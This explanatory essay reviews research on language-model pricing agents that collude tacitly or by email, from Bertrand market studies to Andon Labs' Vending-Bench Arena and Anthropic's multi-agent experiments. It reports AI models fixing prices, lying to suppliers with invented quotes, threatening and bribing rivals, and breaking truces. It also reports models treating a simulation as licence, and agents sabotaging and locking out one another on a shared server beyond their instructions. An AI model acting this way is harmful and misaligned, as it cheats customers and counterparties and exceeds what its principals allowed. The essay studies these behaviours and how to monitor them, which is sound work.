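Fish and colleagues searched the agents' plans to find out why prices stayed high. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60 per cent of the 221 came from agents with the first prompt.

A model's stated reason for a price may not be its real one, so researchers tested whether stated reasons affect prices. They returned to an early period of a finished run, erased one agent's notes, inserted a sentence advising against price cuts that could start a price war, and had the agent choose again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by 0.039 on average. Inserting sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038, so erasing the notes cannot explain both results.

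The test is good evidence that concern about price wars raises prices, but the effect is small. Agents with the second prompt were already charging about 0.22 more than the competitive price, and the inserted sentence added 0.058.

The evidence that the agents retaliated is weaker. When one seller's price was 0.10 lower, its rival's next price was only about 0.01 lower with the first prompt and 0.002 lower with the second. A response that small would not make undercutting unprofitable, although the agents may have responded more strongly to large cuts, which an average could obscure. The agents seem to have been cautious more because they expected retaliation than because they experienced it.

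### Patience, data and the number of sellers

Keppo and colleagues ran the same market with an open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and wrote a discount factor into each prompt, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for an impatient one. They ran each combination ten times for up to 1,000 periods, stopping a run early if all prices stayed within 5 per cent of one another for 100 periods.

They compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But competition is stronger with more sellers, so the competitive price is lower. The same demand formula gives about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. The last column of the table corrects for this.

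| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Above the competitive price for that many sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two impatient** | 1.47 | 0% | 0% |
| **Two patient** | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| **One patient, one impatient** | 1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| **Two patient, one cannot see its rival's prices** | 1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| **Two patient, one a smaller model** | 1.78 | 21% | 21% |
| **Three patient** | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
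| **Four patient** | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| **Five patient** | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

The first two rows fit the patience condition from the coffee shops' game. Two sellers who both charge 1.80 earn 0.327 each per period. The most profitable price cut earns 0.364 once, and if both then return to competition, each earns 0.223. High prices can therefore last if the discount factor is at least

(0.364 − 0.327) / (0.364 − 0.223), or about 0.26.

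Patient agents easily meet this condition and impatient agents do not.

The condition also resolves an apparent conflict with Fish and colleagues, who found that prices hardly changed when they told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Sustaining their average price of 1.69 requires a discount factor of only about 0.17, so a seller can prefer earlier profit and still be patient enough to keep that price.

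When only one agent was patient, the condition failed, yet prices were 10 per cent above the competitive level. Price leadership could explain most of this. If the impatient seller always replies with whatever price earns it most that day, the demand formula implies that the patient seller does best to charge about 1.64, and the other replies with about 1.55. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the two charged about 1.65 and 1.60. Neither seller has to threaten the other for this, just as South could raise its price when North repriced faster.

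Keppo and colleagues attribute the 7 per cent result to detection, because a seller can't punish a price cut it doesn't see. But with a discount factor of 0.95, a trigger strategy would deter cuts from 1.80 even if the rival noticed only one cut in fifty. The agent could also have noticed a cut from its own falling sales. In the run they describe, the agent held its price at 1.60 and did not respond when its rival tried 1.65, so the rival began to undercut it at 1.55. The missing data seem to have kept the two from finding a high price in the first place.

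Patience does not explain the effect of more sellers either. To sustain the monopoly price, two sellers need a discount factor of about 0.39 and five need about 0.62, both well below 0.95. More sellers probably make it harder to settle on one price without talking. Three agents all settled on 2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price for three sellers in this market. They may have found it because it is a round number.

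Keppo and colleagues repeated the two-seller tests with GPT-5-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, using five runs for each combination. Differences in patience and data again lowered prices, but two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, 57 per cent above the competitive price and well above what a monopolist would charge. So many customers left at that price that the sellers' profit gain was only about 0.14, and buyers lost far more than the sellers gained.

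### Four companies' models in one market

Rival firms may use models from different developers. *Who Leads and Who Collects*, from October 2026, placed four sellers in a larger version of this market. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The models were the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods.

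| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Four Claude** | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| **Four Gemini** | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| **Four DeepSeek** | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| **Four GPT** | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| **Two Gemini, two Claude** | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| **Two Gemini, two DeepSeek** | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| **Two Claude, two DeepSeek** | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| **One of each** | 1.41 | 0.02 |

The four GPT sellers earned less than competing sellers would have, but their customers did not benefit. Prices usually drifted far above the monopoly level and never settled. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep prices from settling in most markets.

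Gemini acted as the price leader. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods before Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing them. In markets with Gemini and either Claude or DeepSeek, prices started high and were still high when they levelled off.

In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini, the leader, charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. Its lower price gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 0.87, against 0.59 for Gemini. Across all the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. When a rival undercut them after period 30, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude sellers only 18 per cent. Such infrequent responses make undercutting tempting, since a seller that cuts its price to 1.50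 while three rivals charge the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34.

The differences between individual mixtures are uncertain. After correcting for the number of tests, none of the two-model markets differed reliably from the average of the matching single-model markets. The evidence of lower profits was strongest for the market with one of each model.

### What the agent sees

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), a second study from that October, mostly used one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and varied how it received information and set prices. In the study's main market, the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Each unit costs the seller 0.10, and customers pay up to 0.36.

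One type of agent saw the full price history, including its rival's prices, and set a price every period. Two such agents kept prices so high that buyers received 15 per cent of the gains from trade. The other type saw a summary of its own results and chose a set of probabilities, from which a program drew its prices for the next 25 or 50 periods. When two agents of this type competed, buyers received 95 per cent of the gains.

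In tests of these changes in Calvano and colleagues' market, prices stayed near the monopoly level when the agent had to choose probabilities instead of one price. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved how far prices were above the competitive level, and so did summarising the history. Each version had only five runs, and some runs varied widely, so the exact effects are uncertain.

In mixed pairs, the leader again earned less than its rival. In one run, an agent with the full history charged 0.36 in each of the last 100 periods. Its rival, which chose probabilities based on a summary, matched that price two thirds of the time and otherwise charged one step less. The rival earned 66 per cent of the profit. In another run, Bichler and colleagues hid the leader's prices from the rival. The market price fell from about 0.36 to 0.26, but the rival's share of the profit rose to 71 per cent.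 These are single runs, so they show that such outcomes are possible but not how often they occur.

The studies agree that the seller that supports the high price tends to earn less than the seller priced just below it. They disagree about whether diversity protects buyers, but they tested different kinds of diversity. Keppo and colleagues found that differences in patience, data and type of algorithm all lowered prices, while differences in model size alone hardly did. *Who Leads and Who Collects* varied only the models' developer. The average profit gain there was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could be chance.

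The results on the number of sellers conflict more directly. Keppo and colleagues' four DeepSeek agents ended about 40 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, but the four Claude agents ended 80 per cent of the way. In single runs by Bichler and colleagues, three agents with full histories averaged a price of 0.26 near the end, while four stayed at the 0.36 ceiling. A fourth seller therefore does not guarantee lower prices when the sellers are language models.

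### Dividing the market

Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing products between them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Cournot competition between two firms that could each make two products. One firm had a cost of 40 for the first product and 50 for the second, and its rival had the reverse. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity.

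In the one-period Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both prices are about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. A firm could then earn another 200 by making 20 units of its rival's product, but this would lower that product's price to 60 and cost the rival 600. Fear of retaliation can keep each firm out of the other's market.

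Lin and colleagues paired each of six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek with a copy of itself for 50 rounds. The agents kept notes but could not communicate. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each product ended up with a single seller, and buyers' surplus fell to about 73 per cent of its competitive level. Complete monopoly would have reduced it to 67 per cent. Many of the models divided the products between them, but only a few also held back enough output to harm buyers.

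The prompt weakens the result because it told agents that making very little or none of a product might be profitable, especially if its cost was high. Firms also have a reason to specialise without colluding, since each unit costs 10 less when the lower-cost firm makes it. But GPT-4.1 agents still divided the market when the costs were 49 and 50, so the saving probably doesn't fully explain their behaviour. Some of their notes also mentioned the risk that the competitor would return or retaliate.

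### Telling agents not to collude

The simplest remedy is to forbid collusion in the prompt. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion but did not explain how. The average price set by two patient agents fell from 2.31 (57 per cent above the competitive level) to 1.04 (29 per cent below it).

At a price of 1.04, the agents were selling almost at cost and earned about a tenth of what ordinary competitors would. An owner who noticed this would soon remove the instruction. Impatient GPT-5-mini agents charged about the same without any instruction, although a higher price would have earned them more right away, so the model seems to wrongly treat competing as giving up nearly all its profit. A usable instruction would have to lead to a price near 1.47. Only one of the four tested pairs came close, with an average of 1.44, and one agent in that pair could not see its rival's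 prices.

Another 2026 experiment, *Institutional AI* by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, found that prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, it used Lin and colleagues' market with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in identical pairs and in pairs from different companies. Since both experiments used GPT-5 Mini, the model alone cannot explain the different results. The market may be part of the reason. An agent told not to collude on price can obey by charging less, but an agent that stops making its more expensive product may appear to be cutting costs.

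Asking a model about its intentions is not a reliable way to tell whether it will collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said it would not and that doing so is illegal and unethical. Yet GPT-4 agents had reached high prices without any instruction to collude.

### Requiring different sellers or less data

Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage competing firms to use different algorithms. Their best evidence is that a language model paired with a Q-learning program kept prices close to the competitive level. Requiring different language models would be less dependable. The average price fell to 1.41 with one seller from each of four developers, but two Gemini and two Claude sellers earned more than four Gemini sellers or four Claude sellers. A regulator would have to test each combination and retest it whenever a developer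 released a new version.

Limiting what agents can see has more consistent support. Prices fell when Keppo and colleagues hid one seller's prices from the other, and when Bichler and colleagues hid or summarised market data. Bichler and colleagues suggest that a marketplace could give its sellers' agents delayed or summarised data. But customers still need to see current prices, and an agent can read the same web page as a customer.

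Owners might even choose to give their agent less information. Over 2,000 periods, Bichler and colleagues' agent, which received summarised data, took 71 to 72 per cent of the profit against each of four standard learning algorithms, mainly by undercutting them. An owner facing such a rival has a financial reason to use this design, which also keeps prices low.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

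Since these agents explain themselves in words, an owner or regulator could search their notes for signs of collusion. Fish and colleagues' inserted sentences show that the notes can affect prices, so they are worth reading. But a search for suspicious words would often find the wrong agents. *Who Leads and Who Collects* counted how often each model used certain terms across all its markets:

| Model | Notes mention collusion | Notes mention a price war | Average price with four copies |
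|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek** | 34% | 53% | 1.51 |
| **Gemini** | 23% | 26% | 2.29 |
| **Claude** | 21% | 4% | 1.91 |
| **GPT** | 0.1% | 4% | 2.62 |

DeepSeek agents used the word "collusion" most often, but had the lowest prices when they faced copies of themselves. Half of their runs ended near the competitive price, and even in those runs the agents described the result as tacit collusion. GPT agents almost never mentioned collusion, yet their customers paid the most. A monitor that searched for the word would therefore have flagged the DeepSeek agents, which did the least harm.

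What agents write in their notes also depends on what they see. Bichler and colleagues found that agents discussed the rival's behaviour in 96 to 99 per cent of notes when they saw its prices and the full history, but in only 3 to 6 per cent when they saw summaries and the rival's prices were hidden. An agent can still follow a rival's high price without discussing it, because it can learn from its own sales that the price is profitable. Notes are therefore more useful for investigating prices that already look suspicious than for clearing an agent of collusion.

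### Public rules with penalties

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested rules that an outside system enforces with penalties. They ran 90 simulations without controls, 90 with only the prohibition in the prompt and 90 with enforcement. Enforcement reduced collusion, but the prohibition alone did not. This fits the theory of repeated games, since penalties make high prices less profitable and a prohibition in the prompt does not change profits.

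Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as identical pairs, so the experiment does not support relying on a diversity of models instead of enforcement. But enforcers need a reliable way to recognise collusion. In Lin and colleagues' market, two firms that each make only the product that is cheaper for them to make may be dividing the market or merely saving money. A regulator that does not know the firms' costs would have difficulty telling which, as it would when auditing sellers for regret.

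These experiments don't test some of the methods authorities use against human cartels, such as leniency, which lets the first member to confess escape a fine. Leniency works because that member can hand over messages or describe meetings. Agents that never communicated have no such evidence, and their rivals' prices are usually public already. An owner could report its own agent's notes, but they would prove little about the other seller.

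Another method, untried with language models, is to change how customers find sellers. Keppo and colleagues cite work by Johnson and colleagues, who found that a marketplace can destabilise collusion between Q-learning programs by directing customers to cheaper sellers. The method looks promising for language models too, because it rewards undercutting without anyone having to prove why a price is high. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of every sale may have little reason to adopt it.

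### Calculation or habit

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about price wars, cartels and repeated games. They may therefore work out that a high price is profitable, or they may repeat a lesson from economics textbooks whether or not it applies to the market they are in.

In some results, the models appear to calculate prices rather than recall memorised answers. Keppo and colleagues gave their model the demand formula with unfamiliar numbers, and it came within 5 per cent of the correct competitive price in at least 42 of 50 trials. Without the formula, a single seller experimented with prices and settled within 1 per cent of the monopoly price by period 224. Lin and colleagues chose a market with two products partly because it seldom appears in published texts, which makes memorised answers less likely.

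Bichler and colleagues also paired an agent with a simple program that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it after a period without one. From the third period, the agent matched the program's price exactly. Because the two shared the customers, the program kept making sales and raising its price, and both reached the price ceiling in period 21. The agent may have worked out the program's rule, but copying the last price it saw would have had the same effect.

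Other results look more like habit. All 220 Gemini sellers opened at 3.00, whatever models they faced. In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, the price stayed there, and each seller earned less than half what it would have under competition. Any of them could have earned more by cutting its price, but in their notes they described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no seller had reason to leave.

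A buyer who pays 1.80 is no better off if the seller's agent reached that price by habit rather than by calculation. Habit can be worse for buyers because it can push prices above the monopoly price, where a cartel that calculates correctly would stop. Across the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, customers were worse off on average than they would have been under a cartel.

The difference matters more for how long high prices last. As with the Q-learning programs, a rival gains by undercutting a seller that keeps its price high out of habit, but not one that will retaliate. One of Bichler and colleagues' learning algorithms, which could calculate what every price would have earned, stayed one or two steps below a language model's high price and took 71 per cent of the profit. After about 200 periods the model stopped charging its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19.

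Whether high prices come from a model's habit or from sound calculation also affects who can fix the problem. A developer could train a habit out of a model once, for every shop that uses it. Training could also strengthen the habit. Fish and colleagues point out that models learn from public documents, including antitrust cases and research on collusion, so each new case against a pricing agent may teach later models more about keeping prices high. If the prices come from sound calculation, they will return whenever an owner asks for maximum profit, unless penalties or market rules make high prices less profitable.

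## Agents that can write to their rivals

Sellers that can email a rival can ask what price it will accept, instead of guessing from the prices it sets. If they then agree on a price, they have done what antitrust law most clearly forbids. During 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI models run businesses, put successive generations of models into a simulated market where sellers can email each other.

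### Vending-Bench Arena

The market grew out of a single-model test described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. The model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make money. It finds wholesalers online, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

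In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and report each other to the management. Each agent's score is its own final bank balance, so it gains nothing from a partner's success. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so the Arena resembles Bertrand competition between sellers of identical products.

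### February to June: three Claude models

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, averaged just over $8,000 in five solo runs, against just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the Arena, it organised a price agreement. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that bottled water rose to $3 and quotes the model's comment, "My pricing coordination worked!" According to Andon Labs, quoted in Inc., Opus 4.6 "took concerning actions more often than prior models", including deceiving other players. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, the next Claude models that Andon Labs tested, behaved similarly. Their tactics included using control over a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices.

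Opus 4.8, tested in May, still joined price agreements, but less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other deception. In one game it agreed to a rival's proposal, raised the price of its main drinks by about 34 per cent, and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly." It also threatened price wars, warning one competitor that Opus 4.8 and a third agent had far larger reserves and that the competitor would run out of money first.

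This better-behaved model also earned less. It lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena. In the solo version, Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937, while Opus 4.8 finished outside a top ten whose lowest average was $7,343. Its mistakes were mostly poor business decisions rather than refusals to lie or collude. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, often left its machine mostly empty, and kept the price of Coke well above its competitors' after sales had stopped, even though customers buy the cheapest can.

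The two changes may still have a common cause. Antipov (2026), in *Заработал больше всех — и тут же начал угрожать конкурентам*, reports that Anthropic removed some training on running a business and resisting dishonest parties before Opus 4.8. According to Antipov, Andon Labs thinks the same skills had raised earlier models' earnings and pushed them towards dishonest decisions.

Claude Fable 5 followed in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both.

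Five games is a small sample, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that wide would still occur by chance about one time in ten, so the evidence for a difference is only suggestive. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did. That explains only part of the gap, because even after adjusting for the total number of emails, Fable 5 sent emails about coordination at more than twice the rate of Opus 4.8.

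Fable 5's private reasoning was more unusual than its conduct. In one game it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes it refusing a cartel in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A firm's lawyer might recommend almost the same thing, since matching a rival's price without an agreement is usually lawful. But emails like these can make an agent's pricing look more competitive to an investigator than it is.

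### July: eleven broken truces

In July Andon Labs matched Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

It often refused at first. Antipov reports that it rejected a price agreement as a violation of the Sherman Act, then later proposed one itself. Miranda (2026), in *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir*, adds that it once suggested dividing the market by product instead, reasoning that this would involve no anticompetitive agreement. That reasoning is wrong, because US courts treat a deal between competitors to divide a market much as they treat a deal on prices.

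Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below that price. But Sol turned down Opus 5's schemes, repeatedly reported them to management and argued for removing Opus 5 from the test. Opus 5 responded to refusals with threats and offers of payment.

The agreements did not last. Opus 5 broke 11 of them over the whole round, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. In one game, Opus 5 promised Kimi K3 a truce for the full year, broke it twelve days later and waited a week before admitting it. In another, it sent an email with a subject line about stopping the price war while it was planning further cuts on its most profitable products.

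These counts don't show that Opus 5 was the least reliable partner, because a model that makes more agreements has more chances to break one, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused many. Each breach also helped customers by lowering a price that the sellers had agreed to keep high.

### Why a cartel is a prisoner's dilemma

A cartel removes the conflict over prices only by creating another over who will keep to the agreement. Suppose three machines stand side by side, each can of soda costs its seller $1, and customers buy 60 cans a day from whichever machine is cheapest. The three agents agree on a minimum price of $2.50. Each can then keep to it or cut its price to $2.40. One agent's daily profit is:

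| | It keeps to $2.50 | It cuts to $2.40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither rival cuts** | $30 | $84 |
| **One rival cuts** | $0 | $42 |
| **Both rivals cut** | $0 | $28 |

As in the coffee shops' pricing game, each agent always earns more by cutting its price, yet all three earn less if they all cut. They lose only $2 each at first, but the undercutting can continue until the price reaches $1.10 and each agent earns $2 a day. An email promising to charge $2.50 doesn't change what each agent would earn. Real cartels have the same weakness, since no court will enforce an illegal contract.

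Keeping the promise is profitable only if rivals would retaliate against an agent that broke it. An agent that cuts its price alone for a day gains $54, but each day of price war at $1.10 then costs it $28 compared with the agreement, so two days of war cancel the gain. If rivals would continue the price war until the end of the year, cheating would be profitable only in the last two days. A model that breaks a year-long agreement after twelve days must be either predicting a mild response or pursuing something other than the largest balance.

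Both are plausible. An agent loses little by cheating if its rival accepts a new truce soon after a breach. Opus 5 averaged nearly two breaches per game, which suggests that rivals still accepted its promises after it had broken one.

The agents' goal may matter more. Andon Labs scores each agent on its own balance, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes the July mission as making more money than the other models. An agent that cheats gains an $84 lead over each rival that day, and a price war cannot take that lead away because it costs all three agents the same amount. Retaliation that would deter an agent from cheating for profit therefore would not deter one that is trying only to finish first.

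An agreement can last longer if its members can punish a cheat without hurting themselves. Miranda reports that Opus 5 tried something like this as a wholesaler, offering other agents bulk discounts on condition that they kept to its retail prices. Unlike a price war, which costs everyone money, withdrawing a discount costs only the agent that loses it.

A partner that receives a promise also has little evidence for judging whether it will be kept. In Anthropic's test with lying informants, newer Claude models were better at noticing false reports, but they did so by finding contradictions between sources. That method doesn't work on a promise about next month's price, because there is nothing yet for the promise to contradict.

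### September: no cartels, but lies to suppliers

In the September round, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 played four Arena games. GPT-6 Sol won three of them and averaged $10,530. Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930.

None of the three colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. But all three deceived their suppliers. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had invented the number on purpose.

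Opus 5.5 provided the most methodical example. In a solo run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged these lower prices. It claimed, for instance, that the distributor had charged $0.95 for a can of Coke that had cost it about $1.20. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for sodas and had failed to get its supplier to accept $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price.

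Grok 4.7 told one wholesaler that another charged $2.45 when the real price was $2.55. It also wrote a standing policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments sent to it by mistake. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. It was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers.

Many of these lies occurred in solo runs, so competition did not cause them. A buyer with no rivals still gains from persuading a seller that it has a better offer elsewhere. Human buyers bluff this way too, but a program can invent a full price list in seconds. Opus 5.5's list was convincing because every figure followed the real one.

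The solo balances also make it possible to check whether misconduct goes with higher earnings:

| Model | Average solo balance | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | $15,515 | Never lied |
| **GPT-6 Sol** | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| **Claude Opus 5** | $11,182 | Cartels in all six Arena games, invented quotes |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | $10,937 | Cartels and deception |
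| **Grok 4.7** | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | $9,235 | No collusion, lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | $8,018 | Cartels and deception |
| **GPT-5.5** | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, refused cartels |

Each balance is an average over five or six runs. Opus 5's $11,182 comes from the solo version, where there is nobody to collude with, although several press reports, including TechRepublic's, present it as the result of competing with other models. The highest earner never lied, so a developer need not accept dishonesty to get a capable agent. This does not prove that lying is unprofitable, since a better model may earn more despite its honesty. Paying refunds did not prevent a model from winning either. According to TechRepublic, GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 in refunds over the six Arena games in July and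 still won, while Opus 5 paid $8.54.

### The simulation objection

Nobody lost real money in any of these games, and the agents often knew it. Critics can reasonably ask whether a model that fixes the price of water in a simulation would do the same for a real shop. Three features of the Arena are relevant to this question, and they don't all support the same answer.

Andon Labs' prompt told each agent to maximise its bank balance and that this alone would decide its score. In the round with Mythos Preview, the prompt also threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a page on Anthropic's safety reports that quotes part of it. The results are therefore evidence of what models do when their owner sets a target and lets them decide the limits. Some owners will do that, but others will add a rule, and we can't predict from the Arena results how agents will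 behave then. TechRepublic cites a test of AI agents that managed other agents, in which an explicit instruction against coercion reduced the worst behaviour in all the models. Prohibitions on silent price coordination have had less consistent effects. Running the July games again with one added sentence about antitrust law would be cheap and would reveal more about real deployments than another round without it.

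The Arena also had no enforcement. Agents could complain to the management, but every complaint got the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and nothing followed. In one July game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because it saw no clear penalty. Opus 4.8 skipped one price agreement because it was risky and "probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that had refused to collude, citing ethics and integrity. If newer models hold back mainly because they expect a penalty, they would behave better under close supervision than they did in the Arena, but no better under an owner who never reads the logs.

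The models' awareness of the simulation is the hardest feature to interpret. Fable 5 thought it could skip a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", and Opus 4.8 reasoned that "price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim". People playing Monopoly also do things that would be criminal in the property business, so these remarks weaken the case that the models would fix real prices.

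But they don't remove it. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, though the fraud would have been as imaginary as the cartels. So the model was applying some standard inside the simulation, and that standard allowed price-fixing. Andon Labs speculates that the standard depends on how easily somebody could detect an act rather than how much harm it does. A deployed agent also sees little more than emails and tables of prices, much like those in the Arena, and may wrongly decide that a real market is a test.

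The same doubt applies to good behaviour, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would unobserved. By September the Arena's cartels were well known. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals could reflect a general respect for competition, or training aimed at one embarrassing behaviour. The model still lied to suppliers and refused refunds, which makes targeted training the more likely explanation.

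Andon Labs has since begun a test that directly addresses the objection, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models invent businesses and compete for profit from real customers. Early figures showed 15 businesses that had made 12 sales in total and were all losing money, so there were few profits yet to collude over. The businesses also seem to be in different trades, with names such as Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow, so they have little reason to discuss prices with one another.

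### Anthropic's pricing game

Simpler experiments make it easier to change one condition at a time. In August, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reported a game in which three to eight Claude agents sold goods in Bertrand competition. Each had a wholesale cost of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit.

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would cover which niche. The agents did not need to threaten or bribe each other, as Opus 5 had in July. They had the same costs and the same underlying model, so they had less to disagree about.

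Anthropic then removed every direct channel. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed what each seller charged. Anthropic calls this collusion too, and it fits what other researchers have found with language models that cannot communicate. But matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with identical costs and products also end up at the same price, close to 10, when they compete fiercely. To distinguish collusion from competition, Anthropic would need to report how far above 10 the matched price was, and how many games ended that way.

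If the matched prices were high, a marketplace could not stop collusion by blocking messages between sellers. Blocking them might even make collusion harder to prove, because an investigator who finds a price floor written in an email has a far easier case than one who finds only identical prices.

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. This matches the bottom row of the table in the vending example, where every agent cuts its price and nobody gets the $84. Opus 5's breaches in July paid off only while its rivals kept their word. Copies of one model, reasoning in the same way from the same information, seldom get the chance to break an agreement while the others keep it. In a market full of copies, a cartel may therefore form easily and then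 collapse all at once.

### Three agents on one server

The agents in the pricing game could all gain by reaching an agreement, but Anthropic's other experiment gave agents instructions that they could not all carry out. Three copies of the same model were each told to rewrite a program on a shared server in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, observing the agents for four hours each time. It based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use.

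Each agent soon found that something kept undoing its work. With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other out of the server and disguised their own code to protect it. They had been instructed to finish a job, and nothing in those instructions told them to do any of this.

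Anthropic sorted the conflicts into four groups by outcome. A conflict ended by *force* when one agent shut the others out, by *passivity* when all but one gave up, and in a *truce* when all three agreed on a way to resolve it. The fourth group was conflicts that never settled.

| Model | How the conflicts ended |
|---|---|
| **Sonnet 4.6** | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens unsettled after four hours |
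| **Opus 4.6** | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens unsettled after four hours |
| **Opus 4.8** | Mostly settled within two hours |
| **Mythos Preview** | Mostly settled within two hours, sometimes by force and then a truce |
| **Mythos 5** | Truce in 98 per cent of runs, sometimes after one agent had first won by force |

The two oldest models did worst, and Anthropic attributes their escalation to a repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. But greater ability did not simply make agents more peaceful. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked the others out before seeking a settlement. A more capable agent can do this sooner, and on a real server the damage could be complete before it apologized.

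The agents ended the fight on the server by writing to one another, in files and in the notes attached to code changes. They apologised, explained their instructions, removed their hostile programs and asked a person to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted that its peers had "behaved with integrity" while it had behaved badly. But communication also produced the price floors in the pricing game. If a developer trains agents to settle disputes by message, they will probably use some of that skill when they act for competing sellers, whose customers benefit from competition.

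The server test is also easier for agents than a market in two ways. All three agents were copies of one model, so each could guess fairly well how the others reasoned, and they could refer the problem to a person. Agents of rival firms would have neither advantage. If two companies' purchasing agents want the last shipment of a scarce part, they have no common superior who can choose between them.

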